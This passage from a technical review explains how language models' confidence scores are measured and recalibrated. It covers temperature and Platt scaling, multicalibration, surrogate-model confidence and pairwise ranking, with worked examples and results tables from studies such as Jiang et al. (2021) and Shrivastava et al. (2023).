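For birthdays, if the share seen once is 20% and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples. With a million, it is only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate close to the share seen once, so the minimum could not be much higher. For capitals, which appear in many documents, that share is close to zero, so the formula sets no useful minimum.

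Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that models have often invented references to publications, although most publications appear many times in the data. This is consistent with the formula, which sets only a minimum. They suggest that the way a neural network stores titles may be the cause. They also report that experiments by other researchers largely support the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

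#### The GPT-4 histograms

Kalai and colleagues reprint two histograms from 2023 as evidence that base models are calibrated. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on part of the MMLU exam before and after post-training and grouped the probabilities it gave to all four options, A to D, into bins. The histograms show how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's bars lie close to the diagonal, where the probability equals the fraction correct, while the post-trained model's bars depart from it significantly.

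These histograms became a standard illustration of how post-training can damage calibration. They are now mainly of historical interest because they show one old model on part of one exam. They also support the argument about hallucination only indirectly. On a multiple-choice question, the model's distribution over A to D is both a prediction of text and a set of confidence scores, so the two kinds of calibration coincide, but they can differ on open-ended questions. When each question has exactly one correct option and no "I don't know" option, the limit that Kalai and colleagues prove contains no calibration term.

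### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

The journal version concludes that developers should want a finished model to be poorly calibrated, because it should not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that the distribution of the model's responses matches that of its training text, in the weak sense that δ is small. Their conclusion is compatible with the usual advice that models should be well calibrated, because that advice is about confidence scores, which should match how often the answers are correct.

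Suppose models respond to questions about many obscure people like the one above:

| Behaviour | Error rate | δ | Calibration of confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a random date 80% of the time, with a confidence of 1/365 | 0.80 | 0 | Perfect |
| Gives a random date 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 | Very poor |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.80 | No answers to score |

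The two models that guess produce the same text, so they have the same δ, but the user learns from only one of them that the dates are almost certainly wrong. The model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because abstentions are much more common in its output than in the training text. Being miscalibrated in this sense does not harm the user. The model could also give well-calibrated confidence scores when answering questions about famous people.

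Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could avoid them by looking up answers in a fixed database, using a calculator for arithmetic and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain. Even for base models, δ is a weak test of calibration. A model that gave every plausible response the same probability would have a δ of 0 without having learned anything. ECE is more demanding because it compares confidence with accuracy at many confidence levels, while δ uses a single threshold.

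A model can match its training text and still be badly calibrated about what is true when that text repeats a common misconception. Suppose 70% of the text on some subject repeats a false belief and a base model gives that belief a probability of 0.7. The model has matched the text, but it is badly overconfident if a user reads 0.7 as the chance that the belief is true. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their theory to hold on TruthfulQA, because its correct answers differ from what people commonly write. Post-training can help here even if it harms calibration elsewhere. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after the same post-training that had worsened its calibration on MMLU.

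## Correcting the scores of an existing model: Jiang et al. (2021) and after

Developers can correct a badly calibrated language model either by training it further to produce better scores or by adjusting its scores afterward without changing the model. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tried both on question-answering models in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, usually cited as Jiang et al. (2021) because it appeared in a journal the following year. Its models are far weaker than current ones, and its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still use several of its corrections, and they still have trouble applying a correction to new kinds of questions.

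The main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets. Jiang and colleagues also tested T5 itself and two smaller models, BART and GPT-2. To get a confidence score, they computed the probability of each candidate answer's full text and divided it by the total for all the candidates:

Confidence in answer i = P(answer i | question) / Σ P(answer j | question)

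Suppose a question has three options whose texts have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.07, gives confidence scores of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The scores then cover a fixed list of answers, as an image classifier's do, which avoids the difficulty of scoring free text.

Multiple-choice questions come with a list of candidate answers. The study also used extractive questions, whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage. Scoring every phrase would take too long, so the researchers took the ten most probable first words or word parts, extended each into phrases of up to 20 tokens, and kept the best five as candidates.

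Before any correction, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and many of the high scores were for wrong answers. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

### How the remedies work

**Fine-tuning.** UnifiedQA's original training raised the probability of the correct answer's text without comparing it with the other options. Jiang and colleagues trained the model further with two objectives that include this comparison. The softmax objective minimises −log of the confidence in the correct answer. If the correct answer is the option with confidence 0.57, the loss is 0.56, and it falls further as the confidence approaches 1.

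The margin objective only requires the correct answer to be ahead of each wrong one by a set amount m:

Loss = Σ max(0, m + log P(wrong answer) − log P(correct answer))

If m is 1, the loss is zero only when the correct answer is at least about 2.7 times as probable as each wrong answer. In the example, it is twice as probable as one wrong answer and four times as probable as the other, so only the first adds to the loss, which is 0.31. Once the loss is zero, training stops pushing the model's confidence in the correct answer toward 1, which may be why the margin objective gave slightly better calibration on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning can also change which answer the model prefers. On the question about oxygen and sugar, it raised the probability of "photosynthesis" to 0.83 and lowered that of "respiration" to 0.14.

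**Temperature scaling.** This method leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores with a single number, the temperature T. It raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1:

New confidence in answer i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For example, a temperature of 1.35 turns confidences of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.80, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

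Jiang and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised the average negative log of the confidence in the correct answer, using separate questions with known answers. Minimising ECE instead could have produced useless scores. On four-option questions, an enormous temperature gives every option a confidence of 0.25. Exactly a quarter of the options are correct, so ECE over all the options would be zero, even though the scores would not distinguish correct options from incorrect ones.

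**Decision trees.** The third remedy also leaves the model alone, but it uses more than the raw score. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Besides the raw confidence, the trees receive:

- the entropy of the confidence scores over the candidates, which the paper calls "model uncertainty"
- the model's perplexity on the question, which the paper calls "input uncertainty"
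- the lengths of the question and the answer

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. High perplexity may mean that the question is unlike the training data. The paper's two labels don't correspond to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since either kind can raise entropy and an unfamiliar question mostly involves epistemic uncertainty. Still, the trees are a direct example of uncertainty shaping a confidence score, as Xie and colleagues describe.

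A model may give the right answer a low probability because of how the answer is worded. When a question asked how to describe someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the correct option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while its synonym "dedicated" had 0.94. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues generated many paraphrases of each option by translating it into German and back, kept the five most frequent, and added up their probabilities. More paraphrases generally improved calibration, but with little further gain beyond ten.

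The last remedy is to retrieve the most relevant Wikipedia article and add its first three sentences to the question. The model then recomputes its probabilities with this evidence.

### What the remedies achieved

The table shows accuracy and ECE for the 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA. The main test averages results over several multiple-choice datasets, and the harder test is the exam now called MMLU. None of the test datasets was used to fit the corrections.

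| Method | Main test: accuracy | Main test: ECE | Harder test: accuracy | Harder test: ECE | Extractive: accuracy | Extractive: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UnifiedQA | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 | 0.401 | 0.114 |
| Softmax fine-tuning | 0.767 | 0.065 | 0.433 | 0.161 | 0.394 | 0.110 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.431 | 0.144 | 0.391 | 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling* | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.431 | 0.075 | 0.401 | 0.107 |
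| Decision trees* | 0.771 | 0.055 | 0.431 | 0.088 | 0.402 | 0.103 |
| Paraphrased answers* | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.429 | 0.122 | 0.393 | 0.114 |
| Retrieved text* | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.130 | 0.408 | 0.110 |
| Combination* | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.398 | 0.104 |

*These rows start from the margin-fine-tuned model for multiple-choice questions and from the original UnifiedQA for extractive ones. The combination uses temperature scaling, paraphrases and retrieved text.*

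On the main test, the combination cut ECE from 0.095 to 0.044, but accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.748. Retrieved text seems to have caused the loss, since it lowered accuracy by a similar amount on its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the methods are complementary, but the evidence is weak. Margin fine-tuning and temperature scaling alone reached an ECE of 0.049 on the main test without losing accuracy, and on the harder test they did slightly better than the full combination.

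Temperature scaling also gave the lowest ECE for BART and GPT-2. It helped less with the largest UnifiedQA model, which has 11 billion parameters. Margin fine-tuning had already reduced that model's ECE from 0.067 to 0.034 on the main test, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.036. On the harder test, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.107 to 0.098.

In extractive question answering, ECE fell only from 0.114 to 0.104. Jiang and colleagues suggest that automatically selected phrases are harder to calibrate than options written by people. The scoring method is also a problem because it makes the five candidates' scores sum to 1 even if the correct phrase isn't among them.

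The paper computed ECE over all candidate answers, not just the one the model chose, which makes the calibration error look smaller. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a confidence of 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01, and its chosen answer is right 60% of the time. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.37 for the chosen answers. The other options make up three quarters of the scores and have a gap of about 0.12, so ECE over all candidates is 0.185, half of what it is for the chosen answers alone.

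The paper also didn't report AUROC or any other measure of ranking across questions. Its results therefore show that the scores became better calibrated, but not that they became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

#### A temperature that was too high

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the combination had overcorrected UnifiedQA on the main test. In its reliability diagram, bars at high confidence moved from below the diagonal to above it, so the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

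The temperature learned from the training datasets was 1.35. When the researchers fitted it to the test questions instead, the best value was 1.13, and the bars lay almost exactly on the diagonal. In the four-option example above, a temperature of 1.13 would lower the top score from 0.90 to 0.86 instead of 0.80. The training datasets probably required a higher temperature because UnifiedQA was worse calibrated on them, with an original ECE of 0.133. Fitting the temperature to the test questions required their answers, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

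### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can fix the scale of a confidence score, but it often can't improve how it ranks answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for any strictly increasing function g. With such a function, g(s₁) is greater than g(s₂) exactly when s₁ is greater than s₂, and ties remain ties. Every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one therefore comes out as before, so AUROC can't change. Coverage AUC can't change either.

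In the earlier ten-question example, such a function can repair score B, which ranks the answers perfectly on a bad scale, but not score A, which is the same for every answer. A common choice is Platt scaling, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

New score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

With a = 4 and b = −13.6, it turns score B's 0.99 into 0.992 and its 0.90 into 0.008. Temperature scaling of a single score is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Temperature scaling can't correct score B because, without b, it can't move a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

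*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows how little such a correction may achieve. It applied temperature scaling to stated confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed scores between 0.5 and 1.0 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. This made the severely overconfident scores more cautious but kept their order, so a system that withheld the least confident answers would have made as many mistakes as before at every level of coverage.

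#### Ways around the limit

A correction can change the ranking if it isn't strictly increasing, if it uses more than one score from each question, or if it adds information.

Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same value, so it isn't strictly increasing. When it ties a correct answer with an incorrect one, AUROC falls if the correct answer had the higher score and rises if it had the lower one.

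Temperature scaling uses several scores when a question has three or more options. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two inputs and three possible answers:

| Input | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.29 |
| Second | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.16 |

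At first the model is more confident about the first input, but at the higher temperature it is more confident about the second. Raising the temperature moves probability toward unlikely answers. The first input has two unlikely answers that gain probability, while the second input has only one, because its second most likely answer is already almost as probable as its top one. This reversal can't happen when there are only two possible answers.

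Decision trees can change the ranking because they use information beyond the raw confidence. Two answers with the same raw confidence can get different corrected scores if one question has a much higher perplexity. This could help even score A, if the questions answered wrongly differed measurably from those answered correctly. Fine-tuning, paraphrasing and retrieval can also change the ranking, because they make the model compute new probabilities.

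In Jiang et al. (2021), the trees had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on both multiple-choice tests. But ECE doesn't measure the main thing the trees could have improved, so the comparison may understate their benefit.

#### Evidence from image models

Rabanser and Papernot tested these ideas on selective classifiers, which answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. They compared each classifier's accuracy at every level of coverage with the accuracy it would have if it ranked all its correct answers first. For three networks trained to sort small images into 100 categories, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap between these two accuracies largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order of the predictions.

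They also ran a small test on Gemma 3 4B with science questions and MMLU. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE but did not close the gap, while averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model reduced both. The test covered only one language model, but the result is what we would expect from the mathematics.

An earlier study, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), found a larger effect on ranking in 523 image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories. Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of them. AUROC tended to improve when the fitted temperature was below 1 and to get worse when it was above 1.

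Temperature scaling changes the order of two inputs if their confidence scores cross once between a temperature of 1 and the fitted value. With 1,000 categories, there may be many such pairs. Rabanser and Papernot's argument that only a vanishingly small share of inputs can be reordered, because two scores cross only at isolated temperatures, is therefore too strong. Multiple-choice questions with four options give fewer opportunities for such reordering. Language models also tend to be overconfident and need temperatures above 1, where Galil and colleagues usually saw ranking get worse. Temperature scaling is therefore not a promising way to improve a language model's ranking.

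### Recalibrating current models

More recent work has applied the same corrections to models that write out their reasoning. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families on three sets of math problems. One of their confidence scores was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning before it.

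This score was extremely overconfident, probably because a model that has just written out a calculation is nearly certain of what to write next, even if the calculation is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the problems in GSMHard, a difficult variant of GSM8K, but its answer-token score had an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.091 and isotonic regression to 0.064. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48 across models and datasets. They can't be compared directly with the 1.35 for UnifiedQA because they apply to probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of candidates.

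Recalibrating on just fifty problems with known answers improved calibration substantially, and the hardest dataset needed the fewest. On an easy dataset, a small random sample contains few confident mistakes, so it gives little indication of how overconfident the model is. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately including more mistakes in the sample. That would use labels more efficiently, but the correction would have to account for the sample's artificially low accuracy to avoid making the model underconfident.

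*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a conference abstract describing very similar experiments, concludes that recalibration can recover useful signals from poorly calibrated scores. This is possible only if the scores contain such signals. Qwen3 4B was right on 93.8% of GSM8K problems, and its answer-token score had an ECE of 0.062, exactly its error rate. Nearly every answer must therefore have had a confidence close to 1. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.019, but lowering all the scores to about 0.94 could achieve that without helping anyone find the mistakes.

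### Applying a correction to new questions

The overcorrection Jiang and colleagues found was milder than some later cases. Ma and colleagues learned a correction from one model and dataset, then applied it unchanged to another. The table shows four of the eight combinations they tried, using the answer-token score. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Learned from | Applied to | Change in ECE: isotonic regression | Change in ECE: temperature scaling |
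|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on GSM8K | Llama on GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama on GSMHard | Llama on GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen on GSM8K | Llama on GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Qwen on GSMHard | Llama on GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

The first two rows follow the same pattern as UnifiedQA. A correction learned on easy problems still helps on hard ones, although it lowers confidence too little. A correction learned on hard problems lowers confidence so much that the model becomes badly underconfident on easy ones.

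In the third row, the correction failed almost completely. It raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.658, from 0.166 to 0.824, which is exactly Llama's accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero for nearly every answer. Qwen's temperature of 3.90 was more than twice the 1.82 that suited Llama, and it spread almost all of Llama's probability over the rest of the vocabulary. This probably also explains the apparent success of temperature scaling in the fourth row, because on GSMHard a confidence near zero is closer to Llama's 35% accuracy than its original near-certainty was.

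Afrin and Shihab tested transfer more broadly, using language models as judges. Each judge read a question and another model's answer, then stated the probability that the answer was correct. The main experiment used eight small open models and eight kinds of tasks, including math, code and summarisation. Afrin and Shihab learned each correction on one task and applied it to another, for 448 transfers in total. They counted a transfer as harmful if the Brier score was worse than with no correction.

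| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, learned on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, learned on another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, learned on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, learned on all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, learned on 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

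The simplest method, which fits only one number, did best. Platt scaling's extra number, b, can shift every score up or down to match the accuracy on the original task, which is a disadvantage when the new task is much easier or harder. Each correction learned on a single other task used only 24 answers, which also favours fitting fewer numbers. A fifth of the Platt fits were so flat that they almost erased the differences between scores, which lowered the average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.588.

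Platt scaling learned on another task did more harm to models that were better at judging answers. With four stronger open models, it was harmful in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling learned on 16 answers from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Claude result is only suggestive because it covers a single commercial model and 40 questions per task.

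No method can guarantee good calibration on new questions without some labelled answers or an assumption about how the new questions relate to the old ones. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks on which every answer gets the same score, but 25% of the answers are right on one task and 75% on the other. Without labels the tasks look identical, so any method must give both the same corrected score, which will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

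Corrections learned on one dataset can still work on another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) learned Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied it to the others. Calibration improved for every pair of datasets and for all three confidence signals. The most reliable signal was semantic uncertainty, which is based on whether sampled answers agree in meaning. Agreement may have a more stable relationship with accuracy than token probabilities do, though three datasets are too few to settle this.

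*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that calibrates reasoning models using agreement between answers instead of labels. One version, which also used token probabilities, had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when moved from one math dataset to another. The paper's explanation is that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from dataset to dataset.

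### Separate corrections for groups of questions

A correction fitted to a whole dataset can also fail on parts of it, because errors in different groups of questions cancel out. Jiang and colleagues ended their paper by calling for calibration at a finer level than the whole dataset, and later researchers have developed several ways to do this.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) groups question-answer pairs automatically. A small language model converts each pair into a list of 768 numbers, so that pairs with similar meanings have similar numbers. A program then repeatedly splits the pairs into smaller groups and learns a separate correction for each. Because some groups contain few examples, the most successful version first fits a statistical model that gives each group its own correction but pulls those of small groups toward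 the overall average.

This can change the ranking as well as the scale, because the group adds information that the original score lacked. In the earlier example, the capitals and birthdays all had a confidence of 0.8, but they would get different corrected scores.

On MMLU, the Mistral model's average calibration error within groups was 0.639 with one of the prompts for eliciting stated confidence. Ordinary Platt scaling reduced it to 0.258, and the grouped method reduced it to 0.149. The grouped method had an advantage because it is designed to reduce this error. Manggala and colleagues also claim that it improves ranking, based on the average accuracy of answers above a series of confidence thresholds. But this measure fell from 0.255 to 0.126 under Platt scaling, even though Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged. The measure must therefore also depend on the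 scale of the scores, which makes it poor evidence about ranking.

Small groups also make corrections less certain. Manggala and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any data, but with 1,000 answers in total, it requires about 300 in each bin to keep every corrected score within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. That allows only three bins across all the groups. The experiments show that the method can work well with less data, but without a useful guarantee.

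Multicalibration goes further and requires calibration within many groups that may overlap, such as medical questions and long questions. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard procedure:

1. For every group and every score value, compare the score with the share of answers that are right.
2. Find the combination whose squared gap, multiplied by its share of all answers, is largest.
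3. Replace the score of those answers with their actual accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are small.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by the quantity computed in the second step. The procedure therefore can't return to an earlier set of scores, even though correcting one group may worsen the calibration of another.

Most earlier work had grouped questions by topic. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second language model read each piece of reasoning and noted, for example, whether it expressed doubt, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. These groups can help as long as the reasoning differs consistently between cases where the score is too high and cases where it is too low, even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

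They tested this on Qwen3-8B. For its answers to computer-security questions with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the scores looked well calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Giving the two groups separate confidence scores would lower the Brier score for these answers from about 0.19 to 0.15.

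Across four datasets of factual and exam questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration error within topics stayed about the same. The improvement therefore came mostly from distinguishing between answers that had previously shared a score. When Fedorova and colleagues used only the reasoning groups, calibration within topics was still substantially better than with a single correction for all questions.

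Questions can also be grouped by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* chooses, for each language, which of a model's layers to take confidence from, and adding temperature scaling improves calibration further. Like the decision trees of 2021, these methods do more than adjust a single number, and they can improve ranking only to the extent that the extra information helps predict which answers are right.

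## Taking confidence from a second model: Shrivastava et al. (2023) and after

Recalibration adjusts an existing confidence score, and in 2023 the scores available from the most capable chatbots were poor. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 did not reveal their token probabilities, so users had to rely mostly on the confidence that the models stated. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) proposed taking confidence from a second model, called a surrogate. They paired each answer from GPT-4 with a confidence score from Llama 2, an open model from Meta that was much less accurate but whose probabilities were available to anyone.

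Those models are long out of date, so the study's numbers are now only of historical interest. But many leading models still don't provide their probabilities, and researchers are still testing versions of the method on newer models.

### Stated confidence that hardly varied

Shrivastava and colleagues used 12 multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA, MedQA, two sets of commonsense and science questions, and eight MMLU subjects ranging from law to abstract algebra. They took 250 questions from each, or the whole test if it was smaller. They tried 24 prompts to get stated confidence. Some asked for a number on various scales, some offered phrases such as "very sure", and others had the model explain its confidence first or give it in a follow-up reply. The choice of prompt made little difference.

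GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, so the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within that half. It used only eight different values across all 12 datasets, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. Sampling more randomly and telling the model that it was fine to be less sure both produced more varied numbers, but neither improved coverage AUC because both made the answers less accurate.

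With so many ties, the results also depend on how one handles them. GPT-4's stated confidence had a coverage AUC of 0.805 if a system could answer some of the tied questions and decline others at random, but 0.788 if it had to treat all tied questions alike. The study used the first rule, which is more favorable to stated confidence.

Llama 2's stated confidence was much less informative than its token probabilities. The stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.548, close to guessing, while the probabilities had 0.738. GPT-4's stated confidence had 0.650, so Llama 2's probabilities were better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones than GPT-4's stated confidence was at doing the same for GPT-4's answers.

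### Mixing the two scores

The simplest version of the method replaces GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's confidence in its own answer to the same question. A second version mixes the two:

Mixed confidence = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate confidence

Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's confidence is 0.8 on the first question and 0.3 on the second.

| Weight on the surrogate (α) | First answer | Second answer |
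|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.8999 | 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.8994 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 |

With α = 0.001, the surrogate only breaks ties. It can reverse the order of two answers only if their stated confidences are within about 0.001 of each other, and GPT-4 gives round numbers that are either equal or further apart than that. With α = 0.4, the surrogate can reverse the order even when the stated confidences clearly differ. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 and a surrogate score of 0.3 gets a combined score of 0.69, which puts it below an answer with 0.8 for both.

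### Better ranking, worse calibration

The table shows averages over the 12 datasets for GPT-4's answers, 73.5% of which were right. A random score would therefore have a coverage AUC of 0.735.

| Confidence score | Coverage AUC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Surrogate | 0.821 | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Tie-breaking (α = 0.001) | 0.830 | 0.692 | 0.173 |
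| Mixture (α = 0.4) | 0.834 | 0.699 | 0.123 |

The surrogate ranked GPT-4's answers slightly better than stated confidence did, but it was much worse calibrated. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasised the ranking results and put ECE in an appendix. They preferred ranking measures because a constant score can have a perfect ECE, as score A did, and because a ranking is enough for deciding which questions to leave unanswered or pass to an expert. Their results don't support reading the surrogate score as a probability.

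The calibration is poor because Llama 2's probabilities estimate whether Llama 2 is right, and GPT-4 was right more often. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-4 got 94% right and Llama 2 got 81%. The published errors imply that Llama 2's average confidence was about 57%, which was too low even for its own answers and 37 percentage points too low for GPT-4's.

The surrogate was better calibrated than stated confidence only on the four datasets where GPT-4 did worst: law, econometrics, chemistry and algebra. In algebra, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.420, compared with 0.162 for the surrogate. Llama 2's scores were lower, so they were closer to GPT-4's accuracy when that accuracy was low.

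The mixture's good calibration looks like luck. The errors imply that GPT-4's stated confidence averaged about 0.9 and the surrogate's about 0.5. Mixing them with α = 0.4 gives an average of 0.74, almost exactly GPT-4's accuracy. But Shrivastava and colleagues chose α to improve the ranking, and for another pair of models the best α for ranking may not make average confidence match accuracy. A developer who wanted probabilities would still have to recalibrate the mixture on questions with known answers.

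### Do models find the same questions hard?

Surprisingly, a weaker model's confidence can help predict whether a stronger model's answers are right. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this is because the same questions are hard for both models, so Llama 2's confidence can indicate that a question is difficult even when Llama 2 can't answer it. As evidence, they measured the correlation between which questions GPT-4 and each surrogate got right. It was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse surrogate.

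To see what these correlations mean, let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' accuracies and ρ the correlation. Then:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Using the models' average accuracies gives these approximate figures:

| Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy | Correlation with GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy where the surrogate is right | GPT-4's accuracy where the surrogate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
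| Llama 2 70B | 58.8% | 0.39 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.2% | 0.19 | 82% | 66% |

The questions that the two models get wrong overlap only modestly, so even if Llama 2 70B's confidence scores perfectly identified its own wrong answers, they would flag many questions that GPT-4 answered correctly.

The comparison supports the explanation only weakly, because it involves just two surrogates and the one with the higher correlation is also more accurate. Either property could have made it the better surrogate. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between datasets, since both models did well on OpenbookQA and badly on algebra. Such differences can't raise the AUROC, which the researchers computed within each dataset and then averaged.

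Llama 2's probabilities became less informative as the answering model's accuracy rose above its own, presumably because the two models had fewer difficulties in common. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 for Llama 2's own answers, 0.708 for those of GPT-3.5 (which was about as accurate as Llama 2), 0.671 for Claude-v1.3's and 0.657 for GPT-4's.

### What the study left untested

Shrivastava and colleagues did not check whether the two models had chosen the same answer. If GPT-4 chooses B while Llama 2 gives C a probability of 0.9, the method assigns GPT-4's answer a confidence of 0.9, although Llama 2 gives B a probability of at most 0.1. The models must have chosen different answers on at least about 29% of the questions, because by the formula above exactly one of them was right on that many. An obvious alternative would be to use the probability that Llama 2 gives to GPT-4's answer.

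The choice of α is another weakness. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the best average result across the tasks, which was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3. They don't mention using separate questions to choose α, so the mixture's results may be slightly inflated. The result for tie-breaking is safer because the method uses a tiny α that needs no tuning. For GPT-4, tie-breaking achieved 86% of the mixture's gain in coverage AUC.

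The study also covered only multiple-choice questions, so it avoided the problem of answers with many possible phrasings.

### Comparing questions in pairs

Two years later, the same researchers tried to fix the clustering of stated confidence without a second model. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) used relative confidence estimation, in which they showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. A model that would state 0.9 for both questions has to choose between them.

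They compared each question with up to 15 others picked at random, then converted the choices into scores with methods devised for ranking players in games. One of these is the Elo system used in chess. Every question starts with a rating of 1000. The predicted chance that question i beats question j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

After each comparison, the preferred question gains 400 × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points, and the other loses the same number. Suppose questions 1 and 2 both start at 1000, so each has a predicted chance of 0.5. If the model prefers question 1, their ratings become 1200 and 800. When question 1 is next compared with question 3, which is still at 1000, question 1's predicted chance of winning is 0.76. A win would add 96 points to its rating and a loss would subtract 304, because a less expected result changes the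 ratings more.

The other two methods work on the same principle. Bradley–Terry fits all the scores at once instead of updating them after each comparison. TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each score is.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice datasets. They compared the new scores, which they computed with TrueSkill in this test, to a single stated confidence and to a method that combines the answers and stated confidences from 15 samples.

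| Model | Coverage AUC: stated once | Coverage AUC: 15 samples | Coverage AUC: pairs | AUROC: stated once | AUROC: 15 samples | AUROC: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
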